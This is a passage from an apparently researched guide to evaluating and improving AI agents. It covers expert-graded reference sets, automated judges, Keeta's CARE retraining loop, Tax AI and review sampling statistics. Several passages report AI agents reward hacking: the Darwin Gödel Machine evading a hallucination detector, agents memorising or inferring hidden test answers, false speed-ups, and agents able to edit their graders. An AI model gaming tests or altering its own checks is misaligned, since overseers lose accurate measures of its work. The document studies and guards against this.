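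Shankar and colleagues use two simpler measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. The researchers graded the outputs for two tasks themselves, and EvalGen used 16 of those grades per task to choose its checks. When a model extracted facts from medical conversations, the checks caught 33 percent of bad outputs and wrongly failed 10 percent of good ones. For product descriptions, they caught 73 percent and wrongly failed 39 percent. A company that looked only at overall agreement would not have known whether its checks were mainly missing bad outputs or failing good ones. Today's models are probably better judges than the ones used in 2024.

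Adding a second automated judge doesn't replace the comparison with experts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models evaluating other models can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment, for example because they all prefer fluent answers to accurate ones.

If the judge does badly, developers can rewrite its instructions or add examples, but they should then test it on labeled cases they did not use to make those changes. Verma suggests sending experts the conversations with very low scores, which point to a problem with the agent, and those with borderline scores, which point to a problem with the judge. Neither group would include a failure that the judge scored highly, and all 12 missed failures in the example could be of that kind.

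### Turning an expert's correction into a rule

Experts often express their standards as corrections to particular cases, such as "this invoice should not have been rejected." *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud, describes a system that turns such corrections into rules. The system leaves the original agent unchanged and applies the rules to the agent's output, so an operator can undo a bad rule by switching it off.

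Suppose an agent rejects an invoice because a work authorization form is missing, and an expert explains that this vendor doesn't need one. A language model drafts a rule with conditions, such as the reason for the rejection, and an action, such as continuing to process the invoice. Three checks follow:

1. Is the rule in a format that the software can run?
2. Does it match the invoice that the expert was correcting? If not, the model broadens the conditions.
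3. Does it also match other invoices in a sample of past cases? If so, the model narrows the conditions, for instance by adding the vendor's name.

Ordinary code runs these checks, so the model can't skip them. The cycle repeats up to three times, and if the rule still matches other cases, the expert sees a warning. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. The software then backs up the existing rules and records who approved the new one, when, and for which cases.

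Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues overstate what this process does when they say it "guarantees rule correctness before human approval". The checks show that a rule matches the intended case and few others in the sample, but they can't show that the expert was right about the vendor. They can also miss side effects, because a rule that wrongly matches one invoice in 200 has a 78 percent chance of making no wrong matches in a random sample of 50. Narrowing a rule can also be a mistake, because the other invoices it matched may need the same correction.

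Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues built one open-source version of Agent Gym, for processing invoices, with a suite of software tests for its parts. They report no gain in accuracy and no study of experts using it. Agent Gym is a detailed design for getting expert knowledge into a system without waiting for an engineer, but there is no evidence yet that the rules improve results.

### Keeping the test away from the agent

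An agent that can see a test's answers can pass by memorizing them, even if the loop can't edit the test, so a company also has to hide some test cases from the agent. Memorizing the answers is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls reward hacking a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimize code, and studies it by comparing the scores agents can see with their results on hidden tasks.

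*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Software tests each new version on a coding benchmark, keeps the working versions in an archive, and picks the next ones to modify from that archive. Over 80 rounds, the score on a benchmark of software repair tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agent could change its tools and working methods but not the process that chose among versions.

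Even so, the system sometimes gamed its tests. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese essay on self-improvement research, recounts that when the researchers set the system to reduce hallucinations, it sometimes got around the mechanism for detecting them instead. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming less often when they hid the scoring functions from the agent, but it still occurred.

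The startup Weco tried a stronger separation in AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another that does machine-learning research. Weco let the agents see a public score but used a private one to decide which versions to keep. It also fixed the computing budget for each evaluation, so that a version could not win by using more computation. The starting agent had produced many false speed-ups when asked to write faster code for graphics chips. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the system ran for eight days without human intervention, rejected about 90 percent of its 100 proposed changes, and kept seven successively better versions.

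On a separate benchmark for graphics-chip code, the rate of reward hacking fell from 63 percent to 34 percent, compared with 42 percent for a version tuned by engineers, according to the company blog Noqta. This suggests that selecting on private scores can make cheating less useful, though a third is still a high rate. The figures come from Weco's own report, and nobody has fully reproduced them. Noqta also credits the system with fixing a bug it found in its own evaluation software rather than exploiting it. But an agent with enough access to fix such a bug may also have enough to introduce one, so it would be better for the agent to report the bug to a person.

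Hidden answers can leak through scores. An agent that gets an exact score after each attempt can work out 100 hidden pass/fail labels in about 100 attempts by changing one guess at a time. The AI developer Anthropic had a related problem with research agents. It removed the labels from their working environment and scored their predictions remotely, but found that unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse. Limits helped only when they were very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A company can also return only "pass" or "fail" instead of an exact score, or replace the hidden cases from time to time.

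An agent can adapt to an automated judge without seeing any labels. *EPC* (2026) points out that even a well-calibrated judge can pull an agent toward the judge's preferences by scoring it repeatedly. For example, if the retailer's judge slightly prefers long replies, hundreds of rounds of edits could make replies much longer. The earlier comparison with experts would not reveal this, because the experts graded replies from before the agent adapted. They therefore also need to grade some new replies after the loop has run for a while.

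### Fixed rules for accepting a change

Protecting the cases doesn't help if someone can relax the rules for passing after seeing the results. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes writing the tests for each new capability before building it. For changes that a system makes to itself, Soni fixes five rules:

- The change must produce a verified gain and withstand a simulated attack. A tie is not enough.
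- The system proposing changes cannot edit the rules for accepting them.
- The operator can reverse any accepted change in one step.
- A change cannot pass on the strength of outdated tests alone.
- The gain must be in answers verified as correct by something outside the model, whatever confidence the model reports.

In an experiment with a small model, the loop adopted a strategy it proposed itself, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20 to 70 percent. The rules blocked a candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. The loop adopted no changes on tasks that a capable model already handled well.

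The experiment shows that the rules can work, but it is weak evidence that they usually do. Soni, the sole author, wrote both the system and its tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. The accuracy figures come from a single run, and Soni doesn't report which model was used or how many test questions there were. If there were only ten, correct answers rose from two to seven, and a standard statistical test would not rule out luck, whereas luck could not plausibly explain the same gain in accuracy over a thousand questions.

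Soni also tests the checking software by giving it deliberately broken versions of the system, which it has to reject. Other companies could easily copy this. The retailer, for example, could submit a change that promises every customer a refund, or one that makes replies sound more certain without making them more accurate. If either passed, the retailer would know its test was too weak before a real change exposed the problem.

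### Revising the standard

Even a well-protected standard eventually stops being useful. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that an agent improving against a fixed test will stall once it has learned everything the test can distinguish. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *who evaluates the evaluator* that where a self-improving system levels off depends on how good the system is and how well its developers measure improvement. If every new version of the support agent passes 198 or 199 of the 200 reference cases, the retailer can no longer tell which version is better and needs harder cases.

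A judge can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the cases it judges change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with the company's human standard "judge drift". For example, a judge that the retailer checked on clothing returns may do badly when the company starts selling phones. The experts need to check the judge against their own labels again on recent conversations, and how often they do so is a trade-off between accuracy and cost.

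Who may make these revisions should depend on how much the revisions affect. In Agent Gym, an expert can approve a correction for a particular kind of case, but changing the underlying rules book or the agent's permanent logic requires approval from several stakeholders. Soni lets a system make its own safety policy stricter, while only a person can loosen it. That makes sense when "stricter" means blocking more actions, but it would be a poor rule for the retailer's rubric, because a stricter refund standard could teach the agent to turn away customers with valid claims. A person should approve all changes to the rubric, whether they make it stricter or looser.

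Each score should be stored with the versions of the rubric, the reference set and the judge that produced it. The judge's version includes its model and its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates two changes to a judge: replacing its model with a smaller one, and telling it to choose the lower score when either of two could apply. Either change can shift the scores even when the system under test hasn't changed. Without a record of the judge's version, the retailer could spend days looking for a fault in its support agent.

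When the policy changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Suppose version A of the support agent scored 92 percent under the old refund policy and version B scores 89 percent under the new one. If the retailer relabels the affected reference cases under the new policy and scores A again, A might get only 84 percent, which would make B better by five points. To make this comparison, the retailer has to save A or its outputs. It should also keep the original scores, since they show what the reviewers knew when they approved A.

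If people do the new scoring, they should also regrade some old cases that the policy change does not affect, without seeing their earlier grades. In the study of research ideas, the unchanged control idea revealed that the raters had become more generous. The retailer could mix 20 such conversations into each batch. If the average grade of those conversations moves, part of any apparent change in the agent probably comes from the graders.

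## What agents do with production data

Once people have set the standard, agents can do most of the work between a finished conversation and a tested repair. Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, published a detailed account of this work in October 2026. The report on CARE, by Jiang and colleagues, describes how the loop improves a customer-service model in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. All results are the company's own figures.

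Keeta's support agent originally ran on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4. The company wanted to replace it with CARE-31B, a smaller model it built from the open-weight model Gemma. It trained the first version on GPT-5.4's support conversations. That version completed 93.0 percent of simulated cases, compared with 79.0 percent for Gemma without this training. But 6.42 percent of its simulated conversations contained a confirmed failure, more than for Gemma (5.59 percent) or GPT-5.4 (4.60 percent). Copying good conversations had taught the model Keeta's procedures, but not how to avoid its own mistakes. The improvement loop therefore targets the new model's own failures.

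### Finding failures in live conversations

CARE continuously inspects live conversations. It uses an outside frontier model, one of the most capable commercial models, so that CARE-31B never evaluates itself. The inspecting model receives the dialogue, the tool results, the state of the order and the policy in force. CARE withholds earlier quality scores and the name of the version that produced the conversation, because the inspecting model could otherwise fail a conversation based only on that version's past results.

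A quick screening ranks the conversations by how suspicious they look. CARE can analyze only some of them closely, so it picks the most suspicious, some near the screening threshold, and a sample of rare or unsuspicious ones. The analysis records what the customer asked for, which procedure the agent chose and whether anything the agent did or promised broke a rule, with evidence for each conclusion. A separate review then confirms a failure, accepts the behavior as expected or marks the case inconclusive, and only confirmed failures can lead to training.

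Two refund inquiries from Saudi Arabia show why a single score would not be enough. In one, the agent followed its instructions, even though the customer was annoyed, never got a refund status, and saw an order card from the wrong merchant. The system had not identified the order, so the agent could only ask the customer to pick one, and the card was a suggestion awaiting confirmation. The first review rejected the analysis, and a second accepted the behavior as expected.

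In the other conversation, a customer had paid for desserts that the merchant never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from a different merchant, which had arrived three days earlier. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but again showed a card for the old order, which the customer confirmed. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human agent without anyone having checked the dessert order, and the review confirmed this conversation as a failure.

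Keeta calculates its failure rate by dividing confirmed failures by all conversations in the set, including those that were never closely analyzed. The true rate is probably higher, because screening can miss failures. For example, if inspectors confirmed 200 failures among 10,000 conversations but screening missed another 300, the reported rate would be 2 percent and the true rate 5 percent.

### Deciding what caused a failure

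In the dessert case, the tool that identifies orders had also returned the wrong order. Retraining the model would not repair the tool, so CARE has to work out the cause before it changes anything:

| Cause | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model decided wrongly with sound instructions and tools | The case can become training data |
| The instructions were wrong or ambiguous | Their owner revises them |
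| A tool or the surrounding software failed | Engineers repair it |
| The inspection was wrong | Keeta discards the verdict and recalibrates the inspector |
| A timeout or other technical fault occurred | Staff restore the service, and the case gets no quality label |

Where possible, CARE replays the case and changes one part at a time. If the failure disappears when only the tool changes, the tool is the likely cause. CARE labels a case "unknown" if it can't isolate the cause. If a tool made the earliest error, CARE doesn't train on the model's later errors, because the model was working from bad information. Training on them could teach the model to work around a broken tool, and it would keep doing so after engineers fixed the tool.

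Jiang and colleagues don't report how often these attributions are right, and other research suggests that the task is difficult. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a record may contain hundreds of steps and only one decisive early error. Labels for individual steps are costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step may take substantial subject expertise. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates two measures. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which a method names the exact step that caused the failure, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. If an order-lookup agent caused a failure at step 4 and the method blames the same agent's step 9, the answer counts as correct only for agent accuracy.

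The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the right agent 72.3 percent of the time and the right step 50.0 percent. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a plain automated judge identified the right step in 2 to 4 percent of cases and the type of failure in 18 to 21 percent. A more structured method identified the step in 28 to 31 percent of cases and the type of failure in 42 to 46 percent. The two papers used different test cases, so their percentages are not comparable, and CARE's replays may make it more accurate than the methods in either paper. Knowing the right agent may be enough to send a fault to the responsible team, but CARE also needs the exact step because it trains the model at that point.

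### Repairing one decision

CARE cuts the conversation at the model's first wrong decision. The later turns aren't useful for training because the conversation would have gone differently if the model had decided correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier model, then drafts the smallest change that would have made the decision acceptable.

The repair can use only information that was available to the agent at the time. Suppose a tool reported that the courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing it. The repair may remove the unsupported claim about the kitchen but may not insert an order status that appeared later, because that would train the model to state information it doesn't have. The repair must also follow the policy in force on the day of the conversation, even if Keeta has since changed it. An independent verifier checks these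 conditions and whether the model caused the error, and rejects the repair if any check fails.

The obvious next step would be to train the model to copy the repair. CARE uses on-policy self-distillation instead, in which the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The model writes a new reply to the shortened conversation. A frozen copy of the model processes the same text, but its input also includes the diagnosis and the repair. At each token (a word or part of a word) in the new reply, both copies assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training moves the model's probabilities, p, toward those of the informed copy, q, by reducing this quantity:

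**loss = max(0, Σ q × ln(q / p))**

The sum covers the 32 tokens to which the informed copy gives the highest probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidates, "waiting" and "preparing". The informed copy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125) ≈ 1.15. The loss is zero where the two copies agree, so training has little effect on predictions that the diagnosis doesn't change.

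Keeta compared self-distillation with two alternatives, starting from the same version of the model and using the same 280 repairs. When it trained the model to copy the repairs, the model began making tool calls without stopping and failed a one-case trial. Training it to prefer each repair to the original mistake led it to hand customers to human staff in the first turn. This model completed only 15.1 percent of simulated cases, but its confirmed failure rate was just 1.88 percent because handing over immediately left it little chance to make mistakes. The self-distilled model completed 94.1 percent of cases, with a confirmed failure rate of 1.97 percent.

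Copying had worked for the first version, which used about fifty times as many examples. The result therefore supports self-distillation for small batches of repairs, but it comes from only one update and one training budget. The alternatives might not have collapsed with other settings.

### Results over five rounds

A new version has to pass a simulated test before it can replace the current one. Software builds the test from Keeta's latest procedures and then freezes it, and all the versions in the report faced the same 559 cases. In each case, a language model plays the customer while a program keeps track of the order. A refund counts only if the agent actually issued it, whatever the agent tells the customer. CARE then inspects the simulated conversations for failures, as it does live ones. The combined score gives both results equal weight:

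**S = ½ × [cases completed (%) + (100 − confirmed failures (%))]**

The candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. It then serves some real customers alongside the incumbent, and a person decides whether to release it. These are the results for the first version and the five that followed:

| Version | Simulated cases completed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Online satisfaction compared with the incumbent |
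|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 (incumbent) | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |

The strongest result is the fall in confirmed failures from about 36 to 11 in 559 cases, which is unlikely to be luck. Nearly all of the fall came in the first and last rounds. The rise in completed cases from 93.0 to 94.1 percent amounts to about six cases and could easily be chance. Engineers also changed the harness between versions, so the model may not account for all of either improvement.

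V5's score is probably a little inflated too, because Keeta trained four variants with different versions of the loss and released the one with the highest combined score on this same test. But all four had fewer confirmed failures than V4, with between 10 and 16 each compared with about 23.

Online satisfaction is the share of customer ratings with four or five stars. The first version was 4.57 points behind the incumbent, and V5 was 1.73 points ahead. Jiang and colleagues call this parity because the lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.47). That p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 points behind the incumbent to 6 points ahead. The ratings therefore rule out a deficit as large as the first version's, but not a small one.

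The promotion rule allows one kind of error to offset another. V5 completed about six fewer simulated cases than V4, but it passed because it had about twelve fewer confirmed failures. Averaging the two measures stops a model from passing just because it avoids mistakes by doing nothing. But the score gives every case the same weight, however serious the mistake, so one more forbidden refund could cancel out one fewer reply in the wrong language.

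The rule for the online comparison is less clear. The report doesn't give a minimum result for a version to pass, and V1, V2 and V3 each became the starting point for the next version despite trailing the incumbent by 3 to 8 points. They served only part of the traffic, which limited the harm. Keeta may have been willing to accept worse service for a while so it could learn from the failures.

Replacing the incumbent completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5 percent, and moving half the traffic would cut it by 35.8 percent. V5 also cut the median reply time by 27.7 percent. The cost figure covers fees for the incumbent, the chips that run CARE-31B and a fixed machine cost. It leaves out research, storage and extra operations staff, and its components don't include the outside model that inspects conversations all day. The full saving is therefore smaller, by an amount Keeta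 doesn't estimate.

### Where people act in CARE

An outside frontier model inspects individual conversations, attributes faults and drafts repairs, so people do little of this work. Business staff write the procedures, and component owners fix faults in instructions, tools and software. Cases the inspection can't settle may go to manual review. A person responsible for the system approves each release.

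By the time the approver decides on a release, the candidate has passed the simulated test and served real customers. Jiang and colleagues don't describe what the approver reads, whether that person opens any conversations or how often they refuse a release. The inspection produces a detailed record for each case it analyzes, with links to the evidence, so an approver could check a verdict, but nothing in the process requires it. Jiang and colleagues also haven't yet reported how well the inspection agrees with human graders across Keeta's languages, so an approver who relies on the failure rate can't know how many failures the inspection misses.

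The report suggests making the loop "more closed" by having CARE-31B draft its own repairs, while inspection, attribution and verification stay outside the model. This would reduce Keeta's dependence on a frontier model without removing any human decision. The report also suggests letting the evaluator improve alongside the agent, which is riskier because the test would change along with the agent it measures.

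### Learning from a few complaints

Companies that rely on users to report failures have much less to work with. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's more than 30,000 employees about benefits, company policies and similar matters. In three months, users gave it 495 thumbs-down ratings, often without saying why. Those ratings are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to report a bad answer than a good one.

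The assistant sends each question to one of seven specialized components and may reword it before searching for documents. When asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, it chose the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The team attributed 26 of the 495 complaints to such routing errors and estimated that about 16 came from bad rewording. The rest, more than nine in ten, had other causes, which this round of repairs didn't address.

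An automated judge flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, but only 32 of them were. Shukla and colleagues describe the judge as accurate "at a rate of 77%", but by their counts, 77 percent of its flags were false alarms. The team added only the 32 real errors to 729 existing examples. If it had accepted all 140 flags, about one training example in eight would have included a wrong correction.

The training produced a much smaller router that responded 70 percent faster than the large model, with the same 96 percent accuracy.

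The team read 250 complaints by hand to find ten real rewording errors, and concluded that this would not work at a larger scale. It chose four of the errors as patterns, from which a large model generated 5,000 artificial examples. The team used most of these to train a small model and some to test it. Accuracy rose from 73.8 to 77.5 percent. Because the test questions came from the same generator, the gain mainly shows that the small model learned the generator's patterns, and is weak evidence that employees' own questions got better results.

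### Learning from accountants' corrections

An expert who corrects a mistake during ordinary work provides more information than a thumbs-down. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani et al., 2026) describes Tax AI, a system that OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings built for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Tax AI reads clients' documents and drafts their tax returns, and accountants correct the drafts before filing. It processed 7,000 returns in one season.

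Software compares each draft with the filed return, field by field. A difference may be the agent's mistake, but it could also reflect the accountant's preference or a value taken from last year's return. The system groups similar differences, and only those that recur and pass a review become tasks for OpenAI's Codex. If accountants keep filling in the number of days that a client rented out a property, for example, Codex receives the relevant documents and the expected answers. It looks for the cause, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes a change. Engineers decide what to release, and unclear cases go back to the product team.

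Codex can't change the production records it uses as evidence, but it can edit the grader if it concludes that the grader counts harmless differences as failures. Such an edit is sometimes the right fix, but it can also raise the score without improving the drafts, so an engineer needs to review it separately from changes to the product.

At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75 percent of their fields right, and six weeks later 86 percent did. The returns became more complicated during the season, so easier work doesn't explain the gain. But the account doesn't separate what Codex contributed from what the engineers did. Support for rental properties alone took about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight". And if an accountant overlooks a wrong figure and files it, the system counts that figure as correct.

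### How errors pass downstream

Each stage of these loops works from the output of the stage before, so small error rates compound. Suppose a loop processes 300 real failures. It identifies the right component 90 percent of the time, then finds the right step 80 percent of the time, and then writes a sound repair 95 percent of the time. About 68 percent of the results (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95), or 205, are correct at every stage. The other 95 may look just as convincing in a training file. These rates are invented, but 80 percent is well above the step accuracy in the published tests.

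A wrong attribution can make the results look better. Suppose the retailer's stock tool returns old data, and the loop wrongly identifies the support agent as the reason customers are promised sold-out items. Training then teaches the agent to say that any item might be unavailable. The failure rate falls because the agent makes fewer false promises, but customers get vaguer answers and no engineer learns about the faulty tool. CARE's verifier offers some protection because it rechecks whether the model was at fault. However, it works from the same diagnosis, so a persuasive error can still pass.

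Errors that the agent and the judge share are harder to detect. If the two models tend to miss the same things, the judge may overlook four-fifths of the agent's mistakes instead of a fifth, and the measured failure rate will still fall to zero once the loop has fixed the ones the judge catches.

CARE reduces this risk by using an outside inspector and by checking in simulation what the agent did. This can catch a refund that the agent claimed but never issued, but not a misleading tone that both models rate as acceptable. CARE uses the same inspection procedure to choose training failures and to measure progress, so a kind of failure that the inspector can't recognize would be missing from both, even though the cases are different. The drop to 1.97 percent therefore shows that CARE-31B makes fewer of the mistakes that the inspector can find.

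Rare cases can also disappear when models learn from text that models generated. A situation that arises once in 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in 1,000 generated ones. A model that trains only on those conversations may produce the situation even less often, and the next model has still less chance to learn it. The average score barely changes because the missing cases were a small part of it.

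Keeta counters this by giving rare situations more than their natural share of the first training set. Suppose the set has room for 900 conversations, and three types of case have 100, 600 and 2,000 available. A proportional sample would take about 33, 200 and 667. Keeta's method takes all 100 of the rarest type and 400 of each of the others. In later rounds, it limits how many near-identical repairs can enter the training data. For repeated requests to speak to a person, the limit is usually two.

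These measures only protect cases that reach the selection stage. For the first training set, Keeta excluded conversations that were too long for its training setup and those that the screening could not settle, and unusual problems may be more common in both groups. Tax AI has a similar gap, because a correction that only one accountant makes doesn't form a pattern and so never becomes a task for Codex.

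## Choosing and reviewing the samples people must see

Automated inspection can overlook whole kinds of failure, so people also have to read conversations. The retailer's staff have 50 hours a month for this, enough to read 500 of the 100,000 conversations, so it matters which 500 they read. Some should be critical samples, which a person reviews because an error would have serious consequences or because they test whether the automated checks work.

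### Ways to choose cases

| The retailer picks conversations | What this finds | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Common failures, including kinds nobody expected | Most rare failures |
| Where the agent reports low confidence | Errors on questions the agent rates as hard | Confident errors |
| Where two automated judges disagree | Borderline cases and faults in one judge | Errors that both judges accept |
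| Where an error would cost most | Expensive failures of a known kind | Small losses that repeat thousands of times |
| That look unlike earlier ones | Problems with new products and new kinds of request | New errors in familiar conversations |

Random selection is the only one of these methods that lets reviewers estimate how often the agent fails, because every conversation is equally likely to be chosen. It is also the best way to find problems that nobody thought to look for. For example, according to hamel.dev, a person is likely to notice that a bug occurs only when users paste data from Excel, while a model is likely to miss the pattern.

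Selecting conversations by possible harm is sensible when the retailer knows which ones involve large sums. Staff could read every conversation that ended in a refund above $500. But a $3 overcharge in 20,000 conversations costs customers $60,000, and staff following that rule would read none of them. Selecting by novelty can miss errors in familiar conversations. If the refund policy changes on Monday, customers ask the same questions as on Sunday, and an agent that still quotes the old policy produces conversations that look ordinary.

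Disagreement between judges helps reviewers find failures only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose there are 100 failures and each of two judges misses 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the judges disagree on about 42 failures and both miss about 9. If the judges are similar models and 25 of their misses coincide, they disagree on only 10 and both miss 25. Reviewers are then less likely to find the failures, even though the shorter list of disagreements can look like an improvement.

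### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

Asking the agent how sure it is costs almost nothing, but the answer is often uninformative. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with the one human tester. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced several of these, but the spread suggests that a company switching to a smaller model to save money should not assume the new model's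 confidence reports are still useful.

When choosing cases for review, the order of a model's confidence scores matters more than their size. A model that averages 95 percent confidence when right and 90 percent when wrong is overconfident, but its least confident answers are still the best ones to review. A common measure of this ordering is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) measured 0.471 for a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8 percent. Reviewing its least confident answers would find no more errors than reviewing answers at random.

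Part of the problem seems to be how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have good internal information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence hardly reflects it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, while their next-word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the worst overconfidence occurs when those probabilities are spread out, meaning that the model is unsure. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training cut the rate of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50 percent by more than a factor of ten.

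The retailer can check whether, in a random sample of its agent's conversations, the low-confidence ones fail more often than the rest. Even if they do, low confidence won't flag every failure. If a help article gives the wrong refund period, the agent will quote it confidently, because nothing in the conversation suggests that the article is wrong.

### Why flagged cases alone mislead

The retailer's automated checks flag 2,000 conversations a month. Suppose that reviewers read 200 of these, chosen at random, and 300 of the 98,000 that the checks passed:

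| | Conversations | Reviewed | Real failures found | Estimated failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 980 |

The estimated total is 2,180 failures, and the flags miss 980 of them, or about 45 percent. A retailer that read only flagged conversations would never learn of those 980, even after its loop had fixed the other 1,200.

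The estimate of 980 is rough because it comes from three conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or roughly 200 to 2,800 failures, so the flags could be missing from about 14 to 70 percent of all failures. If four months of samples contained 12 failures in 1,200 conversations, the range would narrow to about 500 to 1,700. But the loop is meant to change the agent, so by the fourth month the retailer would be averaging over several versions.

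Reviewers find six failures to repair per hour in flagged conversations, but only one in about ten hours among the rest. For counting failures, a standard formula for dividing a sample would put roughly 450 of the 500 reviews among the unflagged conversations, because they account for most of the uncertainty. A retailer that needs both repairs and a count has to compromise on how it divides the reviews.

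The reviewers also have to weight what they find. They saw 123 failures in 500 conversations, but 24.6 percent is not the agent's failure rate, because they read far more flagged conversations than a random sample would contain. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 10 flagged conversations, and each unflagged one represents about 327 unflagged ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends planning reviews this way from the start, with a judge scoring everything and people scoring a sample whose selection probabilities the company has set and recorded. If reviewers swap in conversations that look interesting, the company can no longer calculate the right weights.

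### What a small sample can rule out

Even if the 300 unflagged conversations had contained no failures, the retailer could not have ruled out failures among the other unflagged conversations. Dividing three by 300, as before, gives a failure rate of up to about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would be as many as 980 conversations a month.

Random sampling works poorly for rare failures. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 10,000, or about ten times a month. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 percent, chance of including at least one such case. For a 95 percent chance, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take them five years at 50 hours a month. A program could instead check all 100,000 conversations by comparing every address in a reply with the customer's own record, and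 reviewers could read the ones where the addresses differ. This kind of check only helps with rare failures that somebody has thought of.

### Correcting automated scores with a few human ones

Automated judges can score every conversation, but their scores may be systematically too high or too low. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many such scores with a small number of human ones. The judge scores all N cases, and people score a random sample of n. The average difference between judge and human in the sample shows how far off the judge is, and subtracting it corrects the overall average:

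**corrected average = judge's average over N cases − average of (judge's score − human score) over n cases**

The 95 percent confidence interval around the corrected average is

**± 1.96 × √(s²ₑ / n + s²ⱼ / N)**

where sₑ is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and human, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores.

Suppose the retailer's judge rates 10,000 replies from 0 to 10, with an average of 8.2. Experts rate 100 of them, chosen at random, and find that the judge's scores for those are 0.6 points too high on average. The corrected average is 8.2 − 0.6 = 7.6. If sₑ is 1.0 and sⱼ is 1.8, the interval is 7.6 ± 0.20. The experts' 100 ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 2.0, would give an interval of ± 0.39, and the experts would have to rate nearly 400 replies to match the combined method. The judge's ratings alone would give 8.2 ± 0.04, a much narrower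 interval but one centred about 0.6 points too high.

The method does not assume that the judge is accurate. A poor judge's errors vary more, which makes the interval wider, possibly wider than the one from the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. The method does require that the human-rated cases come from the same population as the rest, and that the company settled the judge's instructions without using those cases. The human ratings must also be right, since the method treats them as the truth.

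A reference set to which experts have added known failures breaks the first condition. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the correction becomes biased when the share of good cases differs between the human-labeled set and live traffic. For pass/fail verdicts they recommend an older formula, which assumes only that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both places:

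**failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

The judge in the earlier example found 40 percent of failures in the reference set and wrongly failed 4.44 percent of good conversations. If it flags 5.16 percent of live conversations, the formula gives a failure rate of (5.16 − 4.44) / (40 − 4.44), or about 2 percent, which is the true rate in that example. But a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 5.16 percent, which 180 good conversations are too few to rule out, the estimate would be zero.

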